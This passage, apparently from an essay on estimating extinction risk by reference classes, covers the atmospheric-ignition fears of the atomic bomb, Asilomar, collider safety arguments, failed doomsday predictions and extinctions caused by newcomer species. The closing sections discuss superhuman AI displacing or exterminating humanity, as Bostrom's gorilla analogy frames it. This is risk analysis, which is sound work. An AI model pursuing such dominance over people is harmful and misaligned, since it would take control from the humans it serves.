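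The choice of grouping also changes estimates for events that have happened. Freitas-Groff used the same timeline to estimate how often an invention changes the world as much as writing did. He got 19.5% for inventions that looked potentially transformative, sorted into categories, and 1.4% for historic inventions in general.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 some of the physicists planning the atomic bomb met in Berkeley, where Edward Teller suggested that the bomb might set the air on fire. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains the fear. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and a hot enough explosion could force nitrogen nuclei to fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, and so on around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became the project's scientific director, took a train to discuss the problem with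 Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool. They concluded that they needed more experiments.

Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his estimate relied on theory. The first bomb, exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, did not ignite the atmosphere.

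The probability the scientists had accepted is unclear. According to the science writer John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton had approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. Other retellings give three in a million, about nine times as high. Bethe (1946) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that public concern about a chain reaction in the air was "very well taken" and needed detailed study. According to Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, when another physicist revived the worry thirty years later, Bethe replied that there was "no chance whatever" of such a reaction.

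In 1946, a year after the test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin made the fullest early calculation. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. The reaction can spread only if production exceeds loss. Where they lacked data, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for instance that nitrogen nuclei react whenever they collide with enough energy. Loss still exceeded production at every temperature, but the ratio of loss to production, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the temperature rose. They ended by calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis (quoted in Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2019).

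In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure nitrogen fusion reactions, but nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's team had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, without igniting the atmosphere. Physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated in 1979 that even if the oceans held twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do, igniting them would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

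Nuclear scientists underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test in 1954. They predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the yield was 15. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would add to the explosion, but the other added even more. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

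### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus, SV40, causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. As recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species, became easier to make, people also began to fear bacteria that made new toxins or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend the most worrying experiments.

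In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether and how research with recombinant DNA should continue. They could not calculate the risk as the bomb physicists had, so they ranked types of experiment by judgement, from low risk to high, and matched each level with precautions, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. The participants recommended that most of the work resume under these precautions and that the most dangerous experiments wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976.

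Later experiments suggested that the danger had been small. Researchers put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The altered bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The National Institutes of Health began to relax its rules in the late 1970s. Biologists have since made enormous numbers of recombinant organisms, and nobody has shown that any of them caused an epidemic.

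Recombinant DNA may not belong in a reference class of extinction threats. Most of the scientists who raised the alarm feared outbreaks of cancer or infection, which would have been terrible but would have left survivors. Including it therefore increases the number of cases but adds little evidence about extinction.

### Particle colliders

Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe three disasters that people feared from them. A collision might create a clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert every atomic nucleus it met into more of itself until the whole Earth was strange matter. It might create a black hole that swallowed the planet. Or it might tip empty space into a lower energy state, a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything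 in its path.

The main evidence for safety was Hut and Rees's argument from cosmic rays, but the comparison isn't exact. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris moves fast and may pass through without reacting, whereas beams that collide head-on can leave slow debris. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a team of physicists therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any clumps of strange matter from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields and end up inside newly forming stars, which they would destroy. From the rate at which stars explode, the team calculated in 1999 that the risk was below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

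RHIC began operating in 2000, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, produced its first collisions in 2009. Neither caused a disaster, but this is weak evidence about the size of the risk, because the result would most likely have been the same whether the risk was one in a million or one in a hundred.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculated risk of two in a billion assumes that the calculation is right. Let X be the catastrophe and let A be the statement that the safety argument is sound. Ord and colleagues write the full probability as

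P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report estimates only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose the report puts this at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

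The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is flawed, so refining the report's calculation would hardly change it. The reader's estimate would still be about one in a million even if the report had put the probability at zero.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is probably too low an estimate for most scientific arguments. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The RHIC argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%.

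Ord and colleagues believe that the RHIC argument contained a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored the observation selection effect. Their corrected limit on the risk was even lower, at one in a trillion a year. If Thomas is right about the anthropic shadow, this was not a flaw. But when specialists disagree about whether an argument is sound, they have good reason not to treat P(A) as almost exactly 1.

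This adjustment matters only for very small risks. If an argument gives a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed hardly changes the total. The formula therefore does not support an estimate as large as Ord's 1 in 6.

The hardest part to estimate is P(X|not A). A collider may still be safe if its safety argument is flawed, but the reader has to fall back on the risk they would have assigned without that argument. Estimating that risk requires a base rate, and therefore a reference class. The table below uses RHIC's calculated limit over ten years (two in 100 million) and a 0.3% chance of a flaw, and varies only the fallback rate. The last row assumes a round one million earlier physics experiments, all harmless, and applies the Jeffreys prior.

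| Source of the fallback rate | Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten categories of threatening invention | 1 in 22 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 91 threatening inventions | 1 in 184 | 1 in 61,000 |
| Ord and colleagues' example | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330,000 |
| One million physics experiments | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 47 million |

The highest total is more than 6,000 times the lowest, although the physics is the same in every row. The totals in the top two rows are hard to believe because they carry over the Jeffreys prior's even odds on the first invention. The total in the bottom row is probably too low, since very few of those experiments created conditions that any physicist had reason to fear.

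Ord and colleagues reply that the argument doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove those are safe either. They say there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous and the two risks cancel. Colliders are different because physicists had described specific ways they could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely.

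Adding independent arguments reduces the risk of error more than refining a single one. A 2008 study of black holes at the LHC, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, used three arguments. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep any electric charge, and then those made by cosmic rays would be as dangerous as those made by a collider. If they didn't keep their charge either, they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the three were fully independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. They are not fully independent, because a single mistake about gravity could undermine more than one of them.

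Ord and colleagues still thought in 2008 that the LHC needed further study. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), had to be below 0.15%. They knew of no substantive argument that it was that low. The limit of 1,000 deaths was only an illustration, but their point holds for other limits, because even a 1 in 6.5 million chance of killing 6.5 billion people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths.

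### Whether nature or precautions kept people safe

The laws of physics determined whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth, and careful engineering could not have changed either answer. The one-in-three-million odds of atmospheric ignition described the scientists' uncertainty, since ignition was either physically possible or not. For cases like these, the reference class measures how often frightening hypotheses about nature turn out to be true, which is useful for assessing new ones.

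Biologists took precautions with recombinant DNA, and the research was also less dangerous than people had feared. The lower danger was probably the main reason no disaster occurred, because none followed when regulators relaxed the rules.

Nuclear weapons belong on any list of threatening inventions, but their safety depends on what governments do every year. Judging them harmless ten years after their invention would have meant doing so in 1955, before the Cuban missile crisis. They could still cause a catastrophe, as could any technology whose danger lies in deliberate use. A count of inventions that have not yet caused extinction therefore makes the record look better than it is.

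The list also leaves out technologies that people abandoned as too dangerous. If the 1942 calculations had shown that a bomb was likely to ignite the atmosphere, the physicists would presumably have stopped, and a timeline of inventions would not include the atomic bomb. The safety record of inventions that passed such checks is a fair guide to future inventions only if people keep checking and act on the results. Bostrom doubts that they always would. In his hypothetical, the calculations leave a 1% chance of ignition that ten more years of study could resolve, and the Americans might still go ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

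Another problem is that many old inventions could not have killed everyone even in the worst case, so surviving them is poor evidence about inventions that could. Restricting the class to technologies with a proposed mechanism for killing everyone leaves far fewer trials. Of the three cases described here, only the bomb and the colliders clearly qualify. With two trials, the Jeffreys prior gives exactly 1 in 6, which matches Ord's headline figure by coincidence and comes almost entirely from the prior.

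In all three cases, the feared disaster was also an accident that could have happened even if everyone had behaved responsibly. Bostrom distinguishes this danger from those posed by technologies that let a few individuals cause mass destruction, that reward whichever state strikes first, or whose small harms add up across billions of users. Surviving the first atomic explosion is not evidence about how safe those other technologies are.

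### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without looking. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution.

His main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction during a walk in 1933. In the alternative history, anyone could have set one off with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Other scientists would soon have found the same method, and a ban on glass or batteries would have come too late. Among billions of people, at least a few hundred would probably have been willing to destroy a city. In reality a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium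 or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Szilard could not have known that at the time.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a drop of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, a threshold well short of extinction.

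In *A toy model for technological existential risk*, RobertHarling (2020) used the rule of succession to estimate the chance of drawing a black ball from the urn. He treated drawing a black ball as extinction, and tried several measures of how many balls people have drawn.

| What counts as a draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year since farming began | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
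| A year since about 1770 | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
| $1 billion of world output, since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% |

Harling noticed that the size of the unit hardly affected the answer, but he wasn't sure why. The rule gives m/(n+m+1) for m future draws after n past ones. When both numbers are large, only their ratio matters, so replacing $1 billion with $1 million barely changes the result. Counting units of output instead of years does change the ratio, because economic growth puts most of the output in the future. The 90% figure therefore rests on the assumption that a dollar of output in 2100 carries the same risk as a dollar in 1800.

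The choice of prior is at least as serious a problem. In a comment on Harling's post, Nuño Sempere objected that the rule of succession treats a black ball as certain to turn up eventually, whereas he thought there might be none. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the urn has no black balls, and otherwise uses Laplace's prior. Under Laplace's prior, 250 clear draws have a probability of 1 in 251, but they are certain if the urn has no black balls. After 250 clear years, the credence that there is any black ball therefore falls to 1 in 252, and the risk for the next century is 0.11%, compared with 28% under Laplace's prior alone.

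That is too comforting, because it assumes that the balls in the urn are well mixed. If the dangerous inventions are the ones that need advanced science, the black balls lie near the bottom and the early draws could hardly have included one. Harling raises this possibility himself. Later draws can also become safer, since some inventions reduce the danger of others, as vaccines do for engineered diseases. The record of past draws can't show which effect is stronger, because it would contain no black balls either way.

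The same uncertainty affects any comparison with Ord's 1 in 6. With Freitas-Groff's ten categories and the Jeffreys prior, the risk of extinction would be 15% if four new categories of threatening technology appeared in the next hundred years, and 18% if five did. That pace would be rapid if the first ten were spread evenly across history, but ordinary if most of them appeared in the past two hundred years.

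## Predictions of doom that failed

One can also count predictions of doom instead of feared inventions. People have predicted the end of the world for about two thousand years, and it has not ended on any of the predicted dates so far. The American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return by 21 March 1844, then by 18 April, and one of his followers then calculated a new date, 22 October. Harold Camping, a Christian radio host, announced that the world would end on 21 October 2011. The argument is that if all these predictions were wrong, the next one probably will be too.

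Pessimists Archive (2023), a project that collects old panics about new technology, makes this argument against Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects that an AI much smarter than humans would kill everyone. It compares him to Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who wrote *The Population Bomb* in 1968 and said soon afterwards that "the end" would come within 15 years. The world's population has since grown from 3.5 billion to more than 8 billion without the famines Ehrlich expected, and Pessimists Archive concludes that Yudkowsky will be just as wrong. It also gives reasons that concern AI itself and don't depend on the comparison with Ehrlich. For example, a chess program can practise against itself millions of times, which nobody can do with the real world.

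*Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, by Cold Button Issues, summarises a more general version of the argument, made by the political scientist Ryan Briggs: many people have predicted that superhuman beings would end or transform the world, and as far as anyone knows they have always been wrong. Briggs later said his main point was that fears about AI closely match messianic prophecies.

The best-known reply comes from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. His 2024 essay on the "coffeepocalypse" answers a Twitter thread that went roughly like this: people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. Alexander objects that a single mistaken fear is almost no evidence about the next one, particularly if the person citing it went looking for mistaken fears. There are also plenty of dangers that people took too lightly until they had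 done great harm, such as tobacco and leaded petrol. To make the argument work, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander isn't sure that anyone could. (He adds that the coffee example fails on its own terms. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolutions, and people did organise revolutions in them.)

He admits that his own side argues the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who worries about AI, often points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Few people doubted the point this example supports, that experts can be wrong about what is impossible.

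### How much a warning should count

This class differs from the others because its members are predictions, not hazards. Its record is evidence about how reliable warnings are. To get from there to the chance of a catastrophe, one needs Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a threat is real once someone has warned about it:

P(real | warning) = P(warning | real) × P(real) / P(warning)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 possible threats, 10 are real, so the prior probability that any one of them is real is 1%. Real threats draw warnings 90% of the time and harmless ones 10% of the time.

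| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless threats | 99 | 891 | 990 |

Of the 108 warnings, 9 are right, so a warning raises the estimated probability of a real threat from 1% to about 8%. When real threats are rare, even good warnings are mostly wrong, as 92% are here. Someone looking back over this record could correctly say that the next warning will probably be wrong too, but ignoring it for that reason would mean ignoring an eightfold increase in risk.

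Suppose people warn about half of the real threats and half of the harmless ones. Then 5 of the 500 warnings are correct, and the estimate stays at 1%. A bad record can normally do no more than make a warning uninformative, which leaves the estimate at the prior.

A warning would push the estimate below the prior only if warnings were rarer for real threats than for harmless ones. If real threats drew warnings 10% of the time and harmless ones 50%, a warning would lower the estimate to 0.2%. This pattern could arise because the people who know most about a dangerous project may keep it secret, or because the public may worry about vivid dangers and miss dull ones. But someone who treats a warning as grounds for reassurance has to show that the pattern exists, and a list of failed predictions doesn't show that.

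A list of failures fills in only one cell of the table, the 99, but judging how strong a warning is as evidence takes all four. The top row, for real threats, has no confirmed cases of extinction, so nobody can measure how often a real threat would draw a warning. The usual lists also omit the harmless things that nobody warned about, the 891 in the table, and there may be more of them than critics suppose. It is hard to find anyone who expected trains or electricity to wipe out humanity, though both sometimes appear on lists of technologies that people thought would end the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers were alarmed when overhead wires killed people. If harmless inventions rarely draw warnings of extinction, such a warning is stronger evidence than the long list of failures suggests.

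Under Bayes' rule, raising the estimate for a single hazard from 1% to 1 in 6, a figure as high as Ord's, would require warnings to be about 20 times as likely for a real threat as for a harmless one. No one has evidence of a ratio that high, or evidence that rules it out.

A cruder approach is to treat each prediction as a trial and apply the rule of succession. After 200 failures, the next prediction would have a 1 in 202 chance of coming true. A preacher who predicted the end of the world every day for a year would add 365 failures and make the next warning look much less credible, whoever gave it. The effect disappears over longer periods, for the same reason that the number of near misses cancelled out. If there were 200 predictions in the past 2,000 years, the next century should bring ten more, and the chance that one of them comes true is 4.7%. With 2,000 predictions it is 4.8%, the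 same as the estimate from a plain count of 2,000 years without the end of the world.

### Which predictions belong on the list

The claim that such predictions have *always* been wrong depends on which ones count. These are some of the candidates:

| Warning | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Miller and his followers, 1840s | the return of Christ in 1844 | nothing |
| Von Foerster, 1960 | an infinite population around 2026 | growth slowed |
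| Ehrlich, 1968 | hundreds of millions of deaths by famine | no famine on that scale |
| Ozone loss, 1974 | damage to the ozone layer | damage, then a ban on the chemicals |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | ruined harvests after a nuclear war | no such war |
| Y2K bug, 1990s | computer failures on 1 January 2000 | few failures, after years of repairs |

Of the scientists, Ehrlich was the most clearly wrong. As Demsas (2026) notes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, he was unusually specific, and he said the famines would come within about ten years. Not all of his defenders concede that he was wrong. He died in March 2026, and a tribute that November in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. But Ehrlich predicted mass starvation, which billions of people would have survived.

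The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues did put the word "doomsday" in a title, with the date Friday, 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to almost 2,000 years of population estimates:

population in year t = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the predicted population goes to infinity. The paper warned that its readers' great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death". *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the curve was fairly accurate until about 1993. For the start of 2020, it predicted 27 billion people, more than three times the real number. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) credits von Foerster with one correct assumption, that human ingenuity would keep most people fed.

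It is debatable whether this was a prediction of doom. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper also gave a margin of error of plus or minus five and a half years, so strictly speaking its deadline is 2032.

The warning about nuclear winter hasn't been tested, because there hasn't been a nuclear war since it was made. In 1983 a group of American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from cities burning in such a war could block enough sunlight to cause worldwide crop failures. A sceptic might instead count a related warning that did fail. In 1991 Sagan said that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across much of South Asia, but too little of the smoke rose high enough to do so.

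Yudkowsky's main prediction is also conditional, since it concerns what would happen if someone built a sufficiently capable AI. Pessimists Archive complains that he will never name a date by which he would admit to being wrong. The complaint is reasonable, but without a date his prediction can't yet be counted as a failure. He did once say that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. They will reach that age in about 2027 or 2028, but their survival would be consistent with what he said. A century without a catastrophe wouldn't refute Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 either, because he gives that outcome a probability of 5 in 6.

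If only predictions of universal death or the end of the world count, Ehrlich's don't qualify, and nearly all that do are religious. Counting lesser disasters includes Ehrlich's predictions, but it also includes warnings that were right. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, and the seals failed. In 2004, a year before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, emergency planners rehearsed for a hurricane that would flood the city. Alexander also lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as mass-death events that people predicted, although he doesn't name anyone who predicted the Black Death. The comparison with Ehrlich therefore uses a broad rule to include his famines but a narrow one to exclude the successful warnings.

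### Attempts to count false alarms

Nobody seems to have collected predictions of human extinction according to a fixed rule and scored them all. The lists that circulate online include only failed predictions, whose dates passed without the predicted event.

Rode and Fischbeck's *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019) contains 79 predictions of climate catastrophe by public figures, found through internet searches. The sample is not random. Their later paper, *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts* (2021), reports that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than non-scientists do, but that forecasts which mention it get less attention online. The searches therefore probably favored the most confident predictions, which are also the easiest to prove wrong.

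In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner made a more careful count of warnings about health and the environment. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction, many of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the warning and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the suspected danger did not exist.

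| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | loss of ozone |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several harms | 7 | nuclear power |
| Precautions would bring risks of their own | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | saccharin |

Only 4 of the 88 supposed false alarms, or 5%, met the definition. That share is strikingly low for a list drawn largely from sceptics, but much of the result is due to the definition. It excludes unsettled cases, as well as the false fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. Treating every case except the 28 real risks as a false alarm would raise the share to 68%. Critics could also dispute some of the 28, which include the flavouring monosodium glutamate. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge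 that other researchers might sort the cases differently. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) had already proposed a general definition because critics of regulation had no shared one.

One of the four false alarms came from reasoning with a reference class. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. Every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic, so the base rate seemed to be 100%. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million Americans got the vaccine, which led to some deaths, and no epidemic followed.

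The European Environment Agency, which published the count, has also published two volumes of case studies, most of them about correct early warnings that governments ignored. The editors chose cases to illustrate late action, so the volumes can't be used to estimate how often real dangers are ignored, for comparison with the false alarms. For the first volume, the editors did ask industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received no suitable ones.

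None of the 88 cases tests a prediction of human extinction. At most they show that a reputation for crying wolf can be undeserved.

### Nobody would record a correct prediction

Several writers reply that the record was bound to contain only failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would be here to record one that came true. This is the observation selection effect again. Cold Button Issues extends the argument, suggesting that, for all anyone knows, doomsday preachers "may be great at their job".

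Suppose that 20 independent predictions of extinction each had a 50% chance of coming true. The chance that all 20 would fail is about one in a million, so human survival is strong evidence that the chances were lower. If each prediction had a 1% chance, all 20 would fail 82% of the time, so survival is only weak evidence against chances that low. Both calculations treat survival as evidence, and Thomas's example of Jill the Martian gives good reason to do so.

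The reply shows only that a perfect record of failure isn't surprising for predictions of extinction, since nobody would be left to record a success. The fact that the record is perfect therefore adds little to the case against them. The reply doesn't help Ehrlich, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left plenty of people to write about it.

### Warnings that people acted on

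Some predictions failed because people acted on them. The ozone warning is the best example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would break down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit the gases. Scientists had measured the damage before most of the cuts took effect, so the warning was almost certainly right. It is on the list of 88 because a 1994 book still called it an overreaction.

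The Y2K bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and would confuse 2000 with 1900. The fault was real, since an engineer could set a computer's clock to the last second of 1999 and watch what broke, and programmers spent years repairing it. Little went wrong, even in countries that spent much less on repairs. That may be because those countries had fewer computers, or because they used software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. The engineers who said that old programs would fail were right, but the survivalists who stockpiled food for the end of civilisation were probably wrong, and governments had stopped expecting a disaster well before the date. Whether Y2K counts as a failed prediction depends on whose prediction is meant.

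The reply fails for Ehrlich. *The Population Bomb* opens by declaring that the battle to feed humanity is over, so he was hardly calling for the improvements in farming that fed people. The measures he supported included pressuring India to sterilise men with several children. India sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, many of them under coercion. Whatever effect the sterilisations had on later population growth, they couldn't have saved hundreds of millions of people from starving in the 1970s.

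Anyone can claim afterwards that precautions prevented a disaster, so the claim needs independent evidence, such as the ozone measurements or the clock tests. With such evidence, the case should count as a correct warning. It still gives some reason for optimism about the next threat, but only if people respond to that one too. If they dismiss it because earlier predictions did not come true, they will not take the kind of precautions that prevented those disasters.

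### Warnings from experts

The remaining reply is that scientists and preachers belong in different classes. In *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post about arguments against AI risk, contributor Will Petillo lists the four doomsday scenarios that he thinks had the support of many relevant experts. He counts the fear that population would outgrow the food supply as false, and ozone loss, climate change and nuclear war as real dangers that people have averted or reduced.

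The rule of succession also works for records that contain successes. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (s+1)/(n+2). If a new warning belongs to a class in which three of four warnings were correct, it has a 67% chance of being correct. If it belongs to a class of 200 failed religious prophecies, it has a 0.5% chance. The choice of class changes the estimated probability by a factor of about 135.

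Four cases are too few to support that estimate, and Petillo says he listed them from memory. He left out the 1976 warning of a swine flu epidemic and the fear that recombinant DNA would spread cancer, both of which had serious scientific support. Adding them makes the record three successes out of six and lowers the estimate to 50%. He also defines success generously, counting any warning that pointed to a real danger. If only extinction counted, the experts would have no successes, the same as the preachers.

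Warnings that come with a mechanism are still worth distinguishing from those that don't, because other people can check the mechanism, as physicists did with the fear of igniting the atmosphere. People could check Camping's date only by waiting. Checking allows bad warnings to be dropped before they reach the public. This makes warnings about harmless things rarer, so by Bayes' rule the warnings that remain should count for more.

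The rule for who counts as an expert has to be set before the results are known. Ehrlich, a specialist in butterflies, and von Foerster, a physicist writing about population, were both wrong. A rule that excludes them for working outside their fields would also have to exclude scientists who did the same and were right.

*Memetic Judo #1* puts AI in the expert class because prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are worried about it. Briggs puts it closer to the prophecies because the stories are so similar. The similarity is some evidence against the warnings, because if people tend to tell such stories about any powerful new technology, they will tell them about harmless ones too. But one response to Briggs, which he thought underrated, was that people facing a real danger they don't understand would probably describe it with the stories they already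 know.

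## Species wiped out by more capable newcomers

People who fear AI can also point to what happened to other animals when humans appeared, a precedent that doesn't depend on the record of past warnings. Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but humans have better brains, so "the fate of the gorillas now depends more on us humans" than on the gorillas. Bostrom argued that the fate of people would likewise depend on machines if machines became more intelligent than people.

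This class applies only to AI more capable than people, and it gives the highest estimates of any class based on actual extinctions. The survival record also includes extinctions, but it averages them over millions of years in which most species met no dangerous newcomer. The newcomer class covers only the time after a newcomer arrives, so it estimates the chance of extinction if somebody builds such an AI. Estimating the risk for the century also requires the chance that somebody will build one.

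### One set of extinctions, many estimates

Freitas-Groff's highest figures are for megafauna, which usually means animals of about 45 kilograms or more. Around 50% of megafauna species and 67% of megafauna genera died out between 38,050 and 2,050 BCE, as humans spread across the world. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, but the share is higher for genera because those with few species were more likely to die out. Cardini (2025), in *Destructive by nature?*, puts the losses at almost 180 species and 90 genera, or about two species per lost genus. If those were half of the species and two thirds of the genera, the surviving genera had about four species each.

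Freitas-Groff then looked for other intelligent newcomers. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans, and he knows of no extinctions that followed the arrival of the other seven. Dividing the 50% by eight gives an average of 6.25% per great ape species, and dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He did the same for other groups of victims, dividing by the number of genera (four for great apes, 72 for primates) where the victims were genera.

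| Victims | Humans only | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.076% |
| All mammals, projected over 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

The highest figure in the table is about 1,900 times the lowest.

He also included animals that people had brought to islands. These newcomers have abilities that the native animals have never faced, though they are not always more intelligent. A 2004 study of island birds implied that each mammal predator introduced to an island raised a bird species' chance of extinction by roughly 0.58 percentage points. Introduced herbivores made no difference. So even here the estimate depends on whether AI is more like an introduced predator or an introduced herbivore.

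### What the divisions assume

Using the 50% figure without dividing it assumes that AI would affect people as humans affected large animals. Dividing it by eight assumes that AI is like a great ape picked at random, with a seven in eight chance of being no more dangerous than a gorilla or an orangutan. Dividing it by 450 assumes that AI is like a primate picked at random, which would typically be a monkey or a lemur.

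The estimates all use the same evidence: half the megafauna died out after humans arrived, and other primates caused no comparable extinctions. They differ by a factor of 450 because of disagreement over which animals count as precedents for superhuman AI, so more fossils would not narrow the gap.

Freitas-Groff defends the divisions by noting that other primates, especially great apes, also have large frontal lobes and often use tools. But he thinks humans alone are probably the most useful class, since they most obviously have general intelligence. That seems right. That lemurs have not wiped out other species is weak evidence about a machine that can do nearly everything people can. The drawback is that a class of only humans has one member. The almost 180 lost species are a smaller sample than they seem, because they all met the same newcomer.

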